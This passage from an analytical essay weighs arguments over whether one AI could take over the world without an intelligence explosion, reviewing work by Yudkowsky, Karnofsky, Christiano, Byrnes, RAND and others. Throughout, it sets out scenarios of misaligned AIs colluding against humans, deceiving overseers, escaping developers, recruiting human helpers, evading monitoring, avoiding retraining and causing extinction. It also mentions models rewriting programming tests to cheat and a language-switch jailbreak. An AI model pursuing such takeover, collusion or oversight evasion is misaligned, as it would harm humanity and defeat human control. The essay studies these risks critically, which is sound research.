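History gives some support to both sides. No European state permanently conquered the others in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, largely because they kept combining against the strongest. But it took six coalitions, from 1792 to 1814, to defeat revolutionary and then Napoleonic France. AIs could negotiate far faster than ambassadors did then, but the governments and companies that owned them might not be as quick, especially if Washington and Beijing had to cooperate against an AI in an American data center.

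### Attacking before the others are ready

A coalition that is strong enough can still be too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem* (2023), built a simple model of this. The first capable AI tries to disable all possible rivals for good, while the second tries to put up a defense. The first ends up alone if:

attack time < lag time + defense time

Lag time is how far the second AI is behind the first, and attack time and defense time are how long each side needs to plan and carry out its move. The length of the takeoff makes no difference if it is the same for both AIs. In one example, the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack 6 and a defense 3, so the first AI almost certainly wins. In another, the lag averages 15, an attack 30 and a defense 3, and the first AI's chance of winning is about 0.3%.

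In the model, the attacker has more time than its lead alone, because a rival that has just caught up still needs to prepare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give reasons to expect quick attacks. A hacker needs to find only one hole that the defender hasn't fixed. If each side has the resources to find just one, they will probably find different ones, leaving the attacker's hole open. The defender does better when both sides can search thoroughly, because it may then find nearly all the holes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that an attack will probably take less time than the rival needs either to catch up or to defend itself, which favors a single winner.

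Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, expects the opposite. He argues that rivals only have to stop the leader from dominating them, which usually takes less time than achieving dominance. He adds that a breakthrough doesn't bring power immediately, since more than six years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic bomb. Even if Wu is right that defense is usually faster than attack, the leader could still win because its rivals also have to make up the lag.

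The result depends on when the defense begins. In the model, the second AI starts preparing only after its own takeoff. Suppose an attack takes 20 days, the second AI's takeoff comes 15 days after the first's, and a defense takes 10 days to build. The attack succeeds because the defense isn't ready until day 25. But Christiano expects people to have weaker AIs beforehand. If those AIs can help build the same defense, work can start 15 days sooner and finish on day 10. If only an AI as capable as the attacker could build it, the weaker ones make no difference. So critics have to show that earlier AIs will exist, that they will be useful against the particular attack, and that somebody will put them to work on it.

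### Cooperation among the AIs

The coalition argument assumes that the other AIs would help to stop the leader, which Yudkowsky disputes in *AGI Ruin*. He thinks that if twenty superintelligences with different goals existed alongside humanity, the "natural and obvious equilibrium" would be for the twenty to cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Humans couldn't take part in their agreements, he argues, because humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences.

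Yudkowsky makes the same point about having AIs check each other's work. Suppose people ask an AI to design a nanotechnology system, and its secret goal is to fill the universe with staples. A second AI, whose secret goal is to make paper clips, inspects the design. The first AI could commit itself to giving half the universe to any inspector that lets a dangerous design through. If the second can confirm that commitment by examining the first one's code, both do better by deceiving the humans. He also gives a simpler version, in which the designer hides a new superintelligence in the plans. The inspector can see that this new AI would divide the universe between them, but the humans can't.

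The scenario *AI 2027* describes such a case. DeepCent-2, a Chinese AI, is weaker than Agent-5, an American company's AI, but understands what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same if it could. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both countries give their AIs factories and armies of robots. In 2029 the AIs help negotiate peace, and the two countries agree to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about both nations. Instead, it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

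Each side can check that the other is installing Consensus-1, so the two AIs do not have to trust each other. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own computers that already run the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's computers. Once most of the computers have changed over, Consensus-1 can search for any that either side has hidden.

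This account clearly explains how such a deal could work, but it isn't evidence that AIs would make one. It also relies on self-improvement, since an earlier AI designed Agent-5. By the time of the deal, the Agent-5 collective has been thinking for six months, which feels to it like a century.

The race is closer in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by Steven Veld in which two American companies start only a month behind the leader. The leader's misaligned AI, Agent-4, expects its developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The copy allies with China's best AI, which is also misaligned. Agent-4 later spreads across the internet, and more than a dozen governments begin using it. The two allies gain influence over drones and missiles and work with terrorists on biological weapons. Even so, they estimate their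 chance of taking over at 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other.

They can't count on more because the United States has most of the world's computing power and an AI on its side, Elara-3. They settle for a deal in which they leave Earth alone and receive three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Kokotajlo, who advised on the scenario, found the sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. But the scenario is a useful contrast to *AI 2027*, because the outcome changes when one strong AI refuses to join the others.

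### What a deal would require

To collude, AIs would first have to communicate without people noticing. Developers can make this harder by monitoring messages between AIs, erasing their memories between tasks and giving each one only the information it needs. They can also have several different AIs check the same work, so that a single honest one could expose the rest. These precautions cost money, and they are likely to work less well against AIs much smarter than the people who designed the precautions.

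Next, every participant has to prefer the deal to informing on the others. An AI that shares human goals would have no reason to keep the secret. In Veld's scenario, Elara-3 reports its whole negotiation with the other two AIs to the White House. Even a misaligned AI might inform if people offered it something it wanted and it believed them. A plot among twenty AIs has twenty possible informers, but if they are nearly identical, they may all make the same choice, in which case the larger number adds little to the chance that one informs.

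The AIs also need a reason to believe each other's promises. Yudkowsky's solution is for each to reason about the other's code, which he says takes more than human-level intelligence. This limits his reply, because the first AIs strong enough to be dangerous peers might not yet be able to make such agreements, and people might have some time to use those AIs against one another.

Another solution is for the AIs to build a joint successor, but they would have to know how to give it exactly the goals they had agreed on, which human developers can't yet do reliably. *AI 2027 Response* objects that an AI's values are mixed up with its whole design, so transferring them to a new system might take too much computation to be practical. Two AIs that were unsure what their successor would want might prefer to fight, or might agree to let chance decide which of them was eliminated.

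In Veld's scenario, two misaligned AIs stay loyal to each other because neither can win alone. This method is cruder than the others and doesn't require reading minds or building new ones. Human allies often cooperate for the same reason, and AIs of roughly human ability might too. But each AI would like to betray the other as soon as it could seize power alone, so the alliance lasts only while they remain fairly evenly matched or face a stronger enemy.

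Finally, the AIs that join forces have to be strong enough together to win. In the earlier example of a leader of strength 3 and its five rivals, suppose that people without any AI have a strength of 2. The leader would beat the people alone, 3 to 2. If all five rivals help the people, the defenders win 7 to 3. If all five join the leader, the AIs win 8 to 2. If two join the leader and three help the people, the sides are even at 5 to 5.

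The AIs that make it possible to contain the leader also make a joint takeover possible. People could avoid this with defenses that worked without AI, or with only simple tools. Otherwise, each AI they add to the defense makes them safer from the leader but leaves them relying on one more AI to stay loyal.

### One ruler or many

If the AIs do collude, Soares's conclusion that humanity is in danger may still be right, but not for the reason he gave in 2022. Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences could have developed gradually over ten years, without a sudden leap. To collude, they need a way to reach an agreement and keep it, and showing that they have one takes different evidence from showing that an AI will make a sudden leap.

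A leap might make collusion easier by letting AIs understand each other's code. It could also make collusion unnecessary or less attractive to the leading AI, which would have little reason to share control if it could take over alone. The threat of collusion therefore matters most if the critics are right that no single AI can take over.

Several apparently separate AIs may be copies of one model. In Veld's scenario, more than a dozen governments run copies of Agent-4. Each government may think it has an AI of its own, but all the copies have the same goals. If most companies and armies used copies of one model, that AI might not have to defeat its apparent rivals because they would already be running it. This possibility comes closest to defending the claim that one AI could take over. Even then, the AI's power would come from its wide use, and a sudden gain in general intelligence would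 be only one possible reason for people to adopt it so widely.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with several AIs than with one. Suppose only one AI in ten shares human goals. A single ruling AI would then have a 90% chance of not sharing them, but if there were many AIs, about a tenth would, and humans might protect themselves by joining a coalition, as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could also die in wars between the AIs. Yudkowsky objects that the AIs would have no reason to include us. In Veld's scenario the AIs do have a reason, because people still control most of the world's computers and can decide which AI uses them. People would lose that bargaining power if AIs could seize the computers, or build and run their own without human help.

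## How general ability could turn into physical power: copies, speed and technology

To seize the world's computers, or to build and run its own, an AI would have to turn its ability into control over buildings, machines and people. A superintelligence that had spent months improving itself might do this with inventions nobody can now foresee. People who think an AI could take over without recursive self-improvement usually point to more specific advantages. It could run a huge number of copies of itself and think faster than its opponents, and it might invent technology that makes up for having no factories.

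### How many copies one training run could support

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to show how much power AIs could gain through numbers alone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumed an AI that could do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer. Such an AI has general ability but is no smarter than the people it would have to fight. Karnofsky also assumed that the AIs wanted to overthrow humanity and would work together, because he was asking only whether they could win.

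His estimate relies on the fact that developers need far more computing power to train an AI than to run it afterwards. Using a report by Ajeya Cotra, he supposed that human-level AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes about 10^30 operations, and that one copy needs about 10^14 operations a second. The computing power that trained the AI could then run a single copy for:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

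A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to about 320 million years of work, or roughly 300 million copies working for one year. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought the number would be even higher under Cotra's central assumptions, in which such an AI arrives later.

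Figures from 2025 give a much lower estimate. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of that year. If each copy needed as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, that many operations could run about 160,000 copies for a year.

Real models take less computing power to run than that, and anyone can make a better estimate when a developer publishes a model's size. Language models read and write short pieces of text called tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text, and running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it writes. The model's size cancels out, so the computing power used to train a model is enough to generate about three times as many tokens as its training text contained.

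The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as generating text, so the same computation could have generated about 46 trillion tokens. A copy that writes ten tokens a second, about three times the speed of ordinary speech, produces about 315 million tokens a year. The computation used for training could therefore run about 150,000 copies for a year, or somewhat fewer if they also had to read long documents.

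| Model | Operations to train | Operations per second for one copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's human-level AI | 10^30 | 10^14 | about 320 million |
| Grok 4, at Karnofsky's running cost | 5 × 10^26 | 10^14 | about 160,000 |
| Kimi K2, at ten tokens a second | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^11 | about 150,000 |

A workforce of 150,000 is closer in size to the staff of one very large company than to the population of a country. Neither of these models could do everything a remote worker can. But a developer usually owns more computing power than it uses for a single training run, so it could run more copies than the table shows. Karnofsky's number would become realistic if companies trained on far more text or found ways to run each copy with much less computing power.

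He expected the population to keep growing after the first year. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or research how to run more copies on the same machines. This research is a mild form of recursive self-improvement, but the first 300 million copies don't depend on it. Money might help less than he suggests, since the supply of chips is limited until factories make more.

The calculation compares AIs with people, so it doesn't show that one AI would be ahead of another. A rival that trains a similar model on similar hardware would get a similar number of copies. The leader would have the larger workforce only until the rival caught up, although 300 million copies could do 150 million years of work during a six-month lead. Karnofsky responds to people who expect a balance of power that different companies' AIs might collude, in which case their combined strength would matter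 more than the balance between them. He may be right, but his argument is about many AIs acting together rather than a single AI.

### What the copies would lack

These copies would exist only on servers that other people own and can switch off. They would have no bodies, weapons or factories, and no legal right to hold property. Karnofsky agreed that this would hinder them but did not find it very comforting. He compared them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thought we should worry about such people, and therefore about AIs in the same position.

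In his account, the AIs first need a "headquarters", a property where they can run servers and build things without anyone shutting them down. They could get one through human allies, who can legally buy land, rent computers and sign contracts. People might help for money, because the AIs had deceived or threatened them, or because the AIs sincerely promised to treat them well once in charge. AIs might also misuse the servers they already run on while appearing to do their normal work. If armies had already given them control of many weapons, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

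From there the AIs would buy more property, build more factories and recruit more people. Karnofsky thought they might become strong enough that governments hesitated to attack them, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries today. People might know that the AIs wanted independence and had behaved badly without realizing how large the threat was. He expected some warning signs before open conflict, but pointed out that civil wars also have warning signs, and that people can start fighting very quickly when they see a chance to win.

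Human allies would let an AI get around the legal limits Grace described, but the plan takes time and could fail if any of them revealed it. The plan also depends on how much access companies and armies have already given AI. Karnofsky expected them to give it a lot of access because doing so would be profitable.

He also thought the world might be even more dangerous in many ways if people were more careful and let human-level AI use only a small part of the available computing power. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as having "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped AI could acquire servers, make copies of itself and pay for more, with few other AIs competing for the same machines. It might look to observers like an ordinary business renting computers.

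This second scenario is much closer to takeover by a single AI. It requires a world with a lot of computing power and hardly any AI defending it, which is what Byrnes expects if somebody suddenly discovers a new kind of AI. Christiano expects weaker AIs to be in wide use by then. The same number of escaped copies could therefore be overwhelming in Byrnes's scenario but a manageable crime problem in Christiano's.

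### What faster thinking can and cannot shorten

A developer could use the same computing power to run fewer copies at a higher speed. In principle, three million copies running at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 300 million at human speed, though chips limit how fast any one copy can run.

Speed helps most when an opponent makes decisions at human speed. Suppose a government takes a week to agree on a response to a cyberattack. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast gets the equivalent of nearly two years to prepare its next move. If the defenders have equally fast AIs and let them act without waiting for approval, most of this advantage disappears.

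Speed helps much less when the work involves physical things. Suppose that developing a new weapon takes people 24 months, of which they spend 12 thinking and 12 waiting for experiments to finish and machines to arrive. If only the thinking gets faster, then:

total time = waiting time + (thinking time ÷ speed of thought)

| Speed of thought | Total time |
|---|---|
| Human | 24 months |
| 10 times human | 13.2 months |
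| 100 times human | 12.1 months |
| Unlimited | 12 months |

Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase. An AI with a six-month lead could not finish this project before its rivals caught up, even if it could think infinitely fast.

An AI could finish in time only by spending less time waiting for experiments. If people need 24 rounds of experiments lasting two weeks each, an AI that learns four times as much from each round needs only six, which cuts the wait from about a year to about three months. With enough laboratories, it could also run many experiments at once, if none depended on the results of another. Much depends on how many experiments an AI far beyond human ability would need, and nobody has measured that. The best-developed argument about this concerns nanotechnology.

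### The dispute over nanotechnology

The microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's mail-order protein example are a means of production as well as a weapon. They copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, so the AI doesn't need mines, factories or a supply chain. If one machine made a copy of itself each day, and its copies did the same, there would be about a billion machines after thirty days. If this is possible, an AI would need very little time or infrastructure to turn an idea into an industry.

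Yudkowsky called the machines "diamondoid bacteria". In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal tried to find out what the phrase meant. It did not appear in the scientific literature, and its first use online seemed to be a 2021 Twitter post by Yudkowsky. But scientists had worked on a related idea called diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which would build strong, diamond-like materials by putting each small group of atoms exactly where it belongs. Ordinary chemistry instead lets molecules collide at random.

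The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed factories on this scale in his 1991 thesis. In the early 2000s, a group of researchers called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build one. They planned to start by placing atoms with a tiny tool, then assemble complex structures, then make huge numbers of them at once, and finally build a factory that could make another factory. They hoped to finish every step but the last by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030.

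Almost all their published work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, a tool has to form a chemical bond with its load and then break that bond at the right moment. The physicist compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to a wall, and then tearing your hand away. In the simulation, the carbon atoms usually came away with the tool. One version of the tool failed four times out of five and another failed every time, although a later paper claimed that a better simulation showed the first version working reliably.

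The project's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, did not get far enough to test such a tool. After ten months the team had only a few blurry images of a diamond surface, and without good images nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. The researchers switched to silicon, which is easier to work with, and managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch on its surface. The work on diamond seems to have ended in the early 2010s. titotal considers this an honest failure of a kind common in science, and concludes that at the current rate of research such factories are at least 60 years away, if anyone can build them at all.

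Moriarty told titotal that researchers were a "long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. Yudkowsky had been much too optimistic about this technology before, when he guessed in 1999 that it would arrive by 2010.

*Grey Goo Is Unlikely*, another critique of tiny self-copying machines, includes the objection that anything able to control individual atoms during a reaction would have to closely resemble an enzyme, a kind of protein that living cells already use. If so, an AI might end up with something closer to improved biology than to a microscopic factory.

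This history is good evidence that human scientists will not build Yudkowsky's machines soon. It is weaker evidence about what a superhuman AI could do, as Kokotajlo argued in the discussion under titotal's post. He asked whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of some kind of extremely powerful nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. He admitted that he had more or less made up the 50%, and said that titotal seemed to be guessing too.

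titotal replied that laboratory work would slow an AI down. An AI learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, whereas a good simulation of a chemical reaction may take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and real experiments require people to order parts, prepare samples and repair equipment. The AI could rely on human workers or build an automated laboratory, but neither would be easy to hide. Relying on human workers would limit the AI to their pace, and building the laboratory would also take human workers and probably more than a few years.

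Kokotajlo thought humans could carry out the AIs' instructions without slowing the work to a human pace. He guessed that a million superintelligences "with an obedient human nation of servants" might build the laboratory in less than a year, or a couple of years at most. That may be true, but AIs that rule an obedient nation already have a great deal of power, so nanotechnology would only help them finish a takeover they had already begun by other means. In Yudkowsky's example, by contrast, the AI starts with only an internet connection.

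Another reader tried to separate thinking from experiments by imagining 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers, with perfect memories and a billion years to think. They could use about 10^30 operations for simulations, as many as Karnofsky allowed for training, but could run almost no useful experiments. The reader gave them perhaps a 40% chance of inventing the technology. Others were much more doubtful, because more thought does not help if the existing data fit many answers. The reader also considered the question fairly unimportant, since weaker AIs would have made humans obsolete before such an extreme superintelligence existed.

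Readers of the post on LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky's ideas are influential, also disagreed about how much the argument for danger depended on nanotechnology. Some said it was only an example, and that ruling out one plan does little to show that a cleverer opponent has none. Yudkowsky similarly presents it as a "lower bound" on what an AI could do, because a superintelligence should do at least as well as any plan a human can think of. But a plan that wouldn't work can't set a lower bound. If the clearest example chosen by people who believe in the danger turns out to be impractical, everyone should become at least slightly less confident that the danger is real.

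One commenter argued that easy nanotechnology is essential to the scenario where everyone dies without warning and the AI meets no resistance, but that human civilization could still be vulnerable without it. I think the best way to divide the question is by how long a takeover would take, because a plan that needs factories and supply chains gives people and rival AIs months or years to notice it.

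### Takeover with ordinary technology

Byrnes thinks an AI could take over without exotic nanotechnology. In the discussion under his 2025 essay, a reader granted that somebody might suddenly create a superintelligence, but argued that it would still depend on human industry. The reader thought the AI would need at least a year of real-world experiments to invent a way around supply chains, and that people could find and stop it during that time.

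Byrnes replied that within days or weeks such an AI could earn or steal a lot of money, break into most of the world's computers and make copies of itself. It could then get people to do what it wanted by hiring, bribing, persuading, threatening or tricking them. He thought it would mainly have them stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence and help it attack humanity with biological weapons. This requires an AI far better than any human at hacking and persuasion, but not a new kind of factory.

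The reader then asked how the AI would keep running after it took over. Robots and chips wear out, electricity grids fail within days or weeks if nobody maintains them, and the companies that make spare parts would be gone. The reader expected AIs to need at least 300 years before they could keep producing robots if they had not automated the economy first.

Byrnes asked the reader to imagine that all humans have died and one AI, about as clever as John von Neumann, is left on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots can collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centers, and each new chip can run another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last thirty years, and chips may last for decades if the AI looks after them. The AI would eventually have to make new chips, but with no competitors and plenty of time, it could use slow, simple methods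 that no company would choose today.

This example is a good answer to the worry about the electricity grid, since its AI doesn't use the grid. It also shows that an AI has to act faster than its rivals and the authorities only until it wins, after which it can take as long as it likes to rebuild. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology would make both the takeover and the rebuilding fast, while Byrnes's scenario needs only the takeover to be fast.

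The example works only if nobody is left to interfere. Surviving people could smash the solar panels or take the chips, and a rival AI could keep itself running on scavenged equipment and compete for the same chips. The example also assumes that the AI needs very little computing hardware and power. An AI that needed a large data center could not run on a few panels, and the reader expected the first dangerous systems to need one.

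Byrnes also pointed out that Joseph Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union without superhuman intelligence, even though other people could have jailed him early on. The reader answered that Stalin already held a powerful office and spent years making and breaking alliances. An AI might well do the same, but a slow rise through institutions would give its rivals time to catch up. It would also look more like the gradual transfer of power that Christiano worries about than the result of a sudden leap.

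### Keeping a capable AI from gaining power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people should worry less about an AI's intelligence and more about its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they do not think this has to give it more power.

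Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps towards a loss of control. A capable AI gains power, and then uses it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure the AI has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to prevent the first step. A developer or employer can give an AI only the permissions it needs for its task, monitor what it does, and install automatic cutoffs that stop it when something goes wrong. Engineers already use many such methods to protect computer systems from ordinary faults and dishonest employees.

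They also expect organizations to adopt AI slowly, especially for dangerous work. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Similarly, a company that wants to use AI for something important has to learn where it fails, change its procedures and satisfy regulators. They think an AI would have to prove reliable in less important jobs before anyone gave it a more important one.

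This is a serious objection to scenarios in which people hand power to AI. If it is right, Karnofsky's AIs might spend many years waiting for control of robots and weapons, and people would learn from smaller failures along the way. The objection is less reassuring about an AI that deliberately behaves well until it gets a more important job, because a good record would not reveal its intentions.

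Some places have also adopted AI much faster than others, notably AI companies such as Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the code. An AI running on its developer's computers may be within reach of everything it needs to escape, even if hospitals and power companies have barely started to use it. Slow adoption elsewhere would make it harder for the AI to control physical systems, but would also leave fewer AIs defending those systems.

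Unlike Christiano's argument, Narayanan and Kapoor's does not depend on rival AIs being equally strong. If their controls work, even an AI years ahead of every other would remain a very capable tool. But if the controls work only against AIs of roughly human ability, they would fail after a large enough leap. Byrnes and Yudkowsky believe the controls would fail in that case, so the size of the leap matters as much here as in a contest between AIs.

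### The RAND study of human extinction

In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could physically kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

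The team considered nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. Nuclear weapons did not seem to be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. Humans live in too many places, and there are too few warheads to make all farmland unusable.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A single pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves.

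The team thinks ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But large amounts of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI got them produced and nobody stopped it. According to extracts in The Sociable, a technology news site, the report treats this as a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. The report adds that a capable attacker might combine several methods.

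Vermeer concludes that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. He thinks this would be immensely hard but does not rule out that somebody could build such an AI, perhaps by accident.

The study is useful because it checks each threat against physical limits, such as the number of warheads and the places where people live. It is much less informative about an AI with technology that does not yet exist. The team did not try to estimate how likely any of its scenarios was, and it did not consider whether one AI could carry them out before others intervened.

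Extinction is also a different outcome from takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such dangers, makes this objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. An AI could take control first and decide what to do with people later. If nobody could remove it from power, it would have no reason to hurry, and the isolated survivors who make extinction difficult in RAND's scenarios could no longer save humanity by hiding.

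That is right about the order of events, but it doesn't explain how the AI would gain control in the first place. Some of Vermeer's requirements still apply to that step, because an AI trying to take over would also need physical systems, human helpers and enough secrecy to avoid defeat. It would not need to kill everyone, though, and it would not have to learn to live without people if it kept them working in the mines, factories and power stations.

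## The 2025 dispute over a takeover story without an intelligence explosion

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares tried to show how an AI could overcome all these obstacles without first improving itself into a superintelligence. Their book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world. Critics soon argued that the case for a takeover still relied on a sudden leap, which the story had only moved to an earlier point.

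### The story of Sable

The story begins in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable. Much of Sable's extra ability comes from "parallel scaling", a new technique that improves an AI's thinking by using many computers at once. Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of words, and Galvanic can translate only some of this reasoning into English. Jakub Kraus, who reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), notes that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was unsolved when the book appeared.

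Galvanic leaves Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and Sable begins to make plans of its own. It later escapes the company's control, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. During this time it cannot improve itself much. The intelligence explosion and the nanotechnology that Yudkowsky has often described come only after humanity has lost control of the planet to Sable. Sable then covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels and sends probes into space.

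Without an intelligence explosion, Sable's takeover is slow, and the plague alone lasts for years. One system can win this way only if no people or other AIs stop it during that time. According to Kraus, the story's intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects that an AI started the plague. He finds this hard to believe, especially in a world with AI as capable as Sable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the story differently in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He thinks the story is consistent with people suspecting roughly what is happening, and he doubts that anyone would shut down all the data centers at the first sign of trouble.

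Yudkowsky and Soares stress in *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, that the story "isn't a prediction". They accept that any one detailed path is very unlikely, but think many paths lead to the same outcome. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a takeover needs a long series of improbable successes. Mowshowitz answered that Sable tries several approaches and keeps backup plans, so one failure does not end its attempt.

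Backups can greatly improve the AI's odds. In a hypothetical takeover with ten steps, an AI with an 80% chance of succeeding at each step has about an 11% chance of completing all ten. If it has two independent ways to do each step, its chance of succeeding at each rises to 96%, and its chance of completing all ten rises to about 66%. But the two ways may not be independent, because a failed first attempt can warn people to block the second. Both men could therefore be right about different scenarios, depending on how well people respond to the first failure.

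### Collier's objection and Harms's reply

Clara Collier also worries about superintelligent AI, but the book did not persuade her. In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review for the magazine Asterisk, she argued that it depends on AI going sharply from below human ability to far above it, and that Yudkowsky and Soares barely explain why they expect this. She wrote that AI progress has been fast but has followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there. This is good evidence against a sudden jump within the range of human ability, though weaker evidence about what happens above that range.

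Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) to an earlier wording of the review, in which Collier had called an intelligence explosion a key part of the argument. Harms thinks an explosion is at least somewhat likely, but he went through the book's main claims and concluded that they did not depend on one. He argued that people could fail to control an AI's goals, and that it could want power, even if its abilities had grown slowly. He pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had written about an AI that could not improve itself much, to show that their argument did not need self-improvement.

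Harms also thought Collier had conflated the speed of progress with the number of AIs. A very fast takeoff might let the first AI seize everything, which he believes is Yudkowsky's default guess, but several AIs could take off at about the same time. Smooth progress can be fast, too. *AI 2027* extends existing trends and still forecasts an intelligence explosion.

In the discussion under his post, Collier agreed that she had gone too far. While writing the review, she had tried to distinguish between an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity, but had ended up using the most extreme version. She withdrew the claim about an intelligence explosion but kept the one about a discontinuity, arguing that the story makes sense only if there is a radical break between Sable and earlier AIs. Her review now refers to a fast takeoff in the passages Harms had criticized.

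She objected to the book's certainty. She would have accepted the claim that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. She thought the case for disaster might be plausible without a discontinuity, but could not see how it could be certain. Harms agreed that the book does not prove that disaster is certain, and said he would be surprised if it gave anyone Yudkowsky's level of confidence. They still disagreed about how new Sable is and what an AI like it could do.

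### Whether Sable is itself a leap

Collier described Sable as an AI that overnight gains a completely new ability and desire to escape and take over the world. One commenter answered that Sable has only become better at a general ability it already had, which is to keep generating solutions to a problem until one works. Versions of Claude had already cheated on programming tests by rewriting them, and the commenter thought an AI with the same habits and more time to think would naturally get around stronger safeguards.

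Another commenter compared Sable with OpenAI's reasoning models, which also combined several large advances within about one generation. OpenAI trained them to use software tools, to reason privately before answering and to learn from text that other AIs had written. By this standard, Sable's three technical advances are a bit more dramatic than recent trends suggest but not magical. The commenter also quoted Yudkowsky and Soares's observation that AIs had thought about avoiding retraining as early as 2024.

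Collier replied that none of the earlier AIs in the story could deliberately change itself during training to become a better reasoner. The commenter agreed that this ability was new. It also means that Sable improves itself a little before the takeover, and this overnight progress helps to make the rest of the plot possible. This is not the runaway loop of the 2008 argument, because Sable remains far below a vast superintelligence until it has won.

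In *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context also says that Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable abilities that the most powerful models of 2025 lacked, which is why it changed some details in its video based on the story. It thought models could plausibly gain those abilities within a few years. Ordinary progress might therefore be enough to produce an AI like Sable.

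Collier objected that if the step is small and Sable is just a stronger version of earlier AIs, studying how those AIs misbehaved should help people control it. The book's answer is that a modest change can defeat a safeguard that worked before. In 2022, for example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes. Two years later, people could still get around some of this training by asking in Portuguese.

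Sable's way of thinking changes during the night, and Galvanic's monitoring tools stop working. A third commenter observed that the same change also makes Sable more capable, so the company can no longer monitor its thoughts just as they become more dangerous. The commenter added that the story could instead have had an update scramble Sable's reasoning without making it smarter, and the monitoring would still have failed.

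These examples show that a safeguard can fail suddenly while an AI is improving smoothly. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2021, when he argued that an AI able to hide 95% would wait to act until it could hide everything. But to take over, Sable must also overcome everyone outside the company. Even if Galvanic fails to notice Sable's plans, other people could still catch it later, perhaps with AIs of their own.

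Some readers who took the danger seriously still thought the book assumed a leap. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and recommended the book, said Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to imagine a single AI going "from zero to scary too fast for anyone to notice". He did not understand why they expected this, even after arguing with them about it.

### Better than experts but unable to take over

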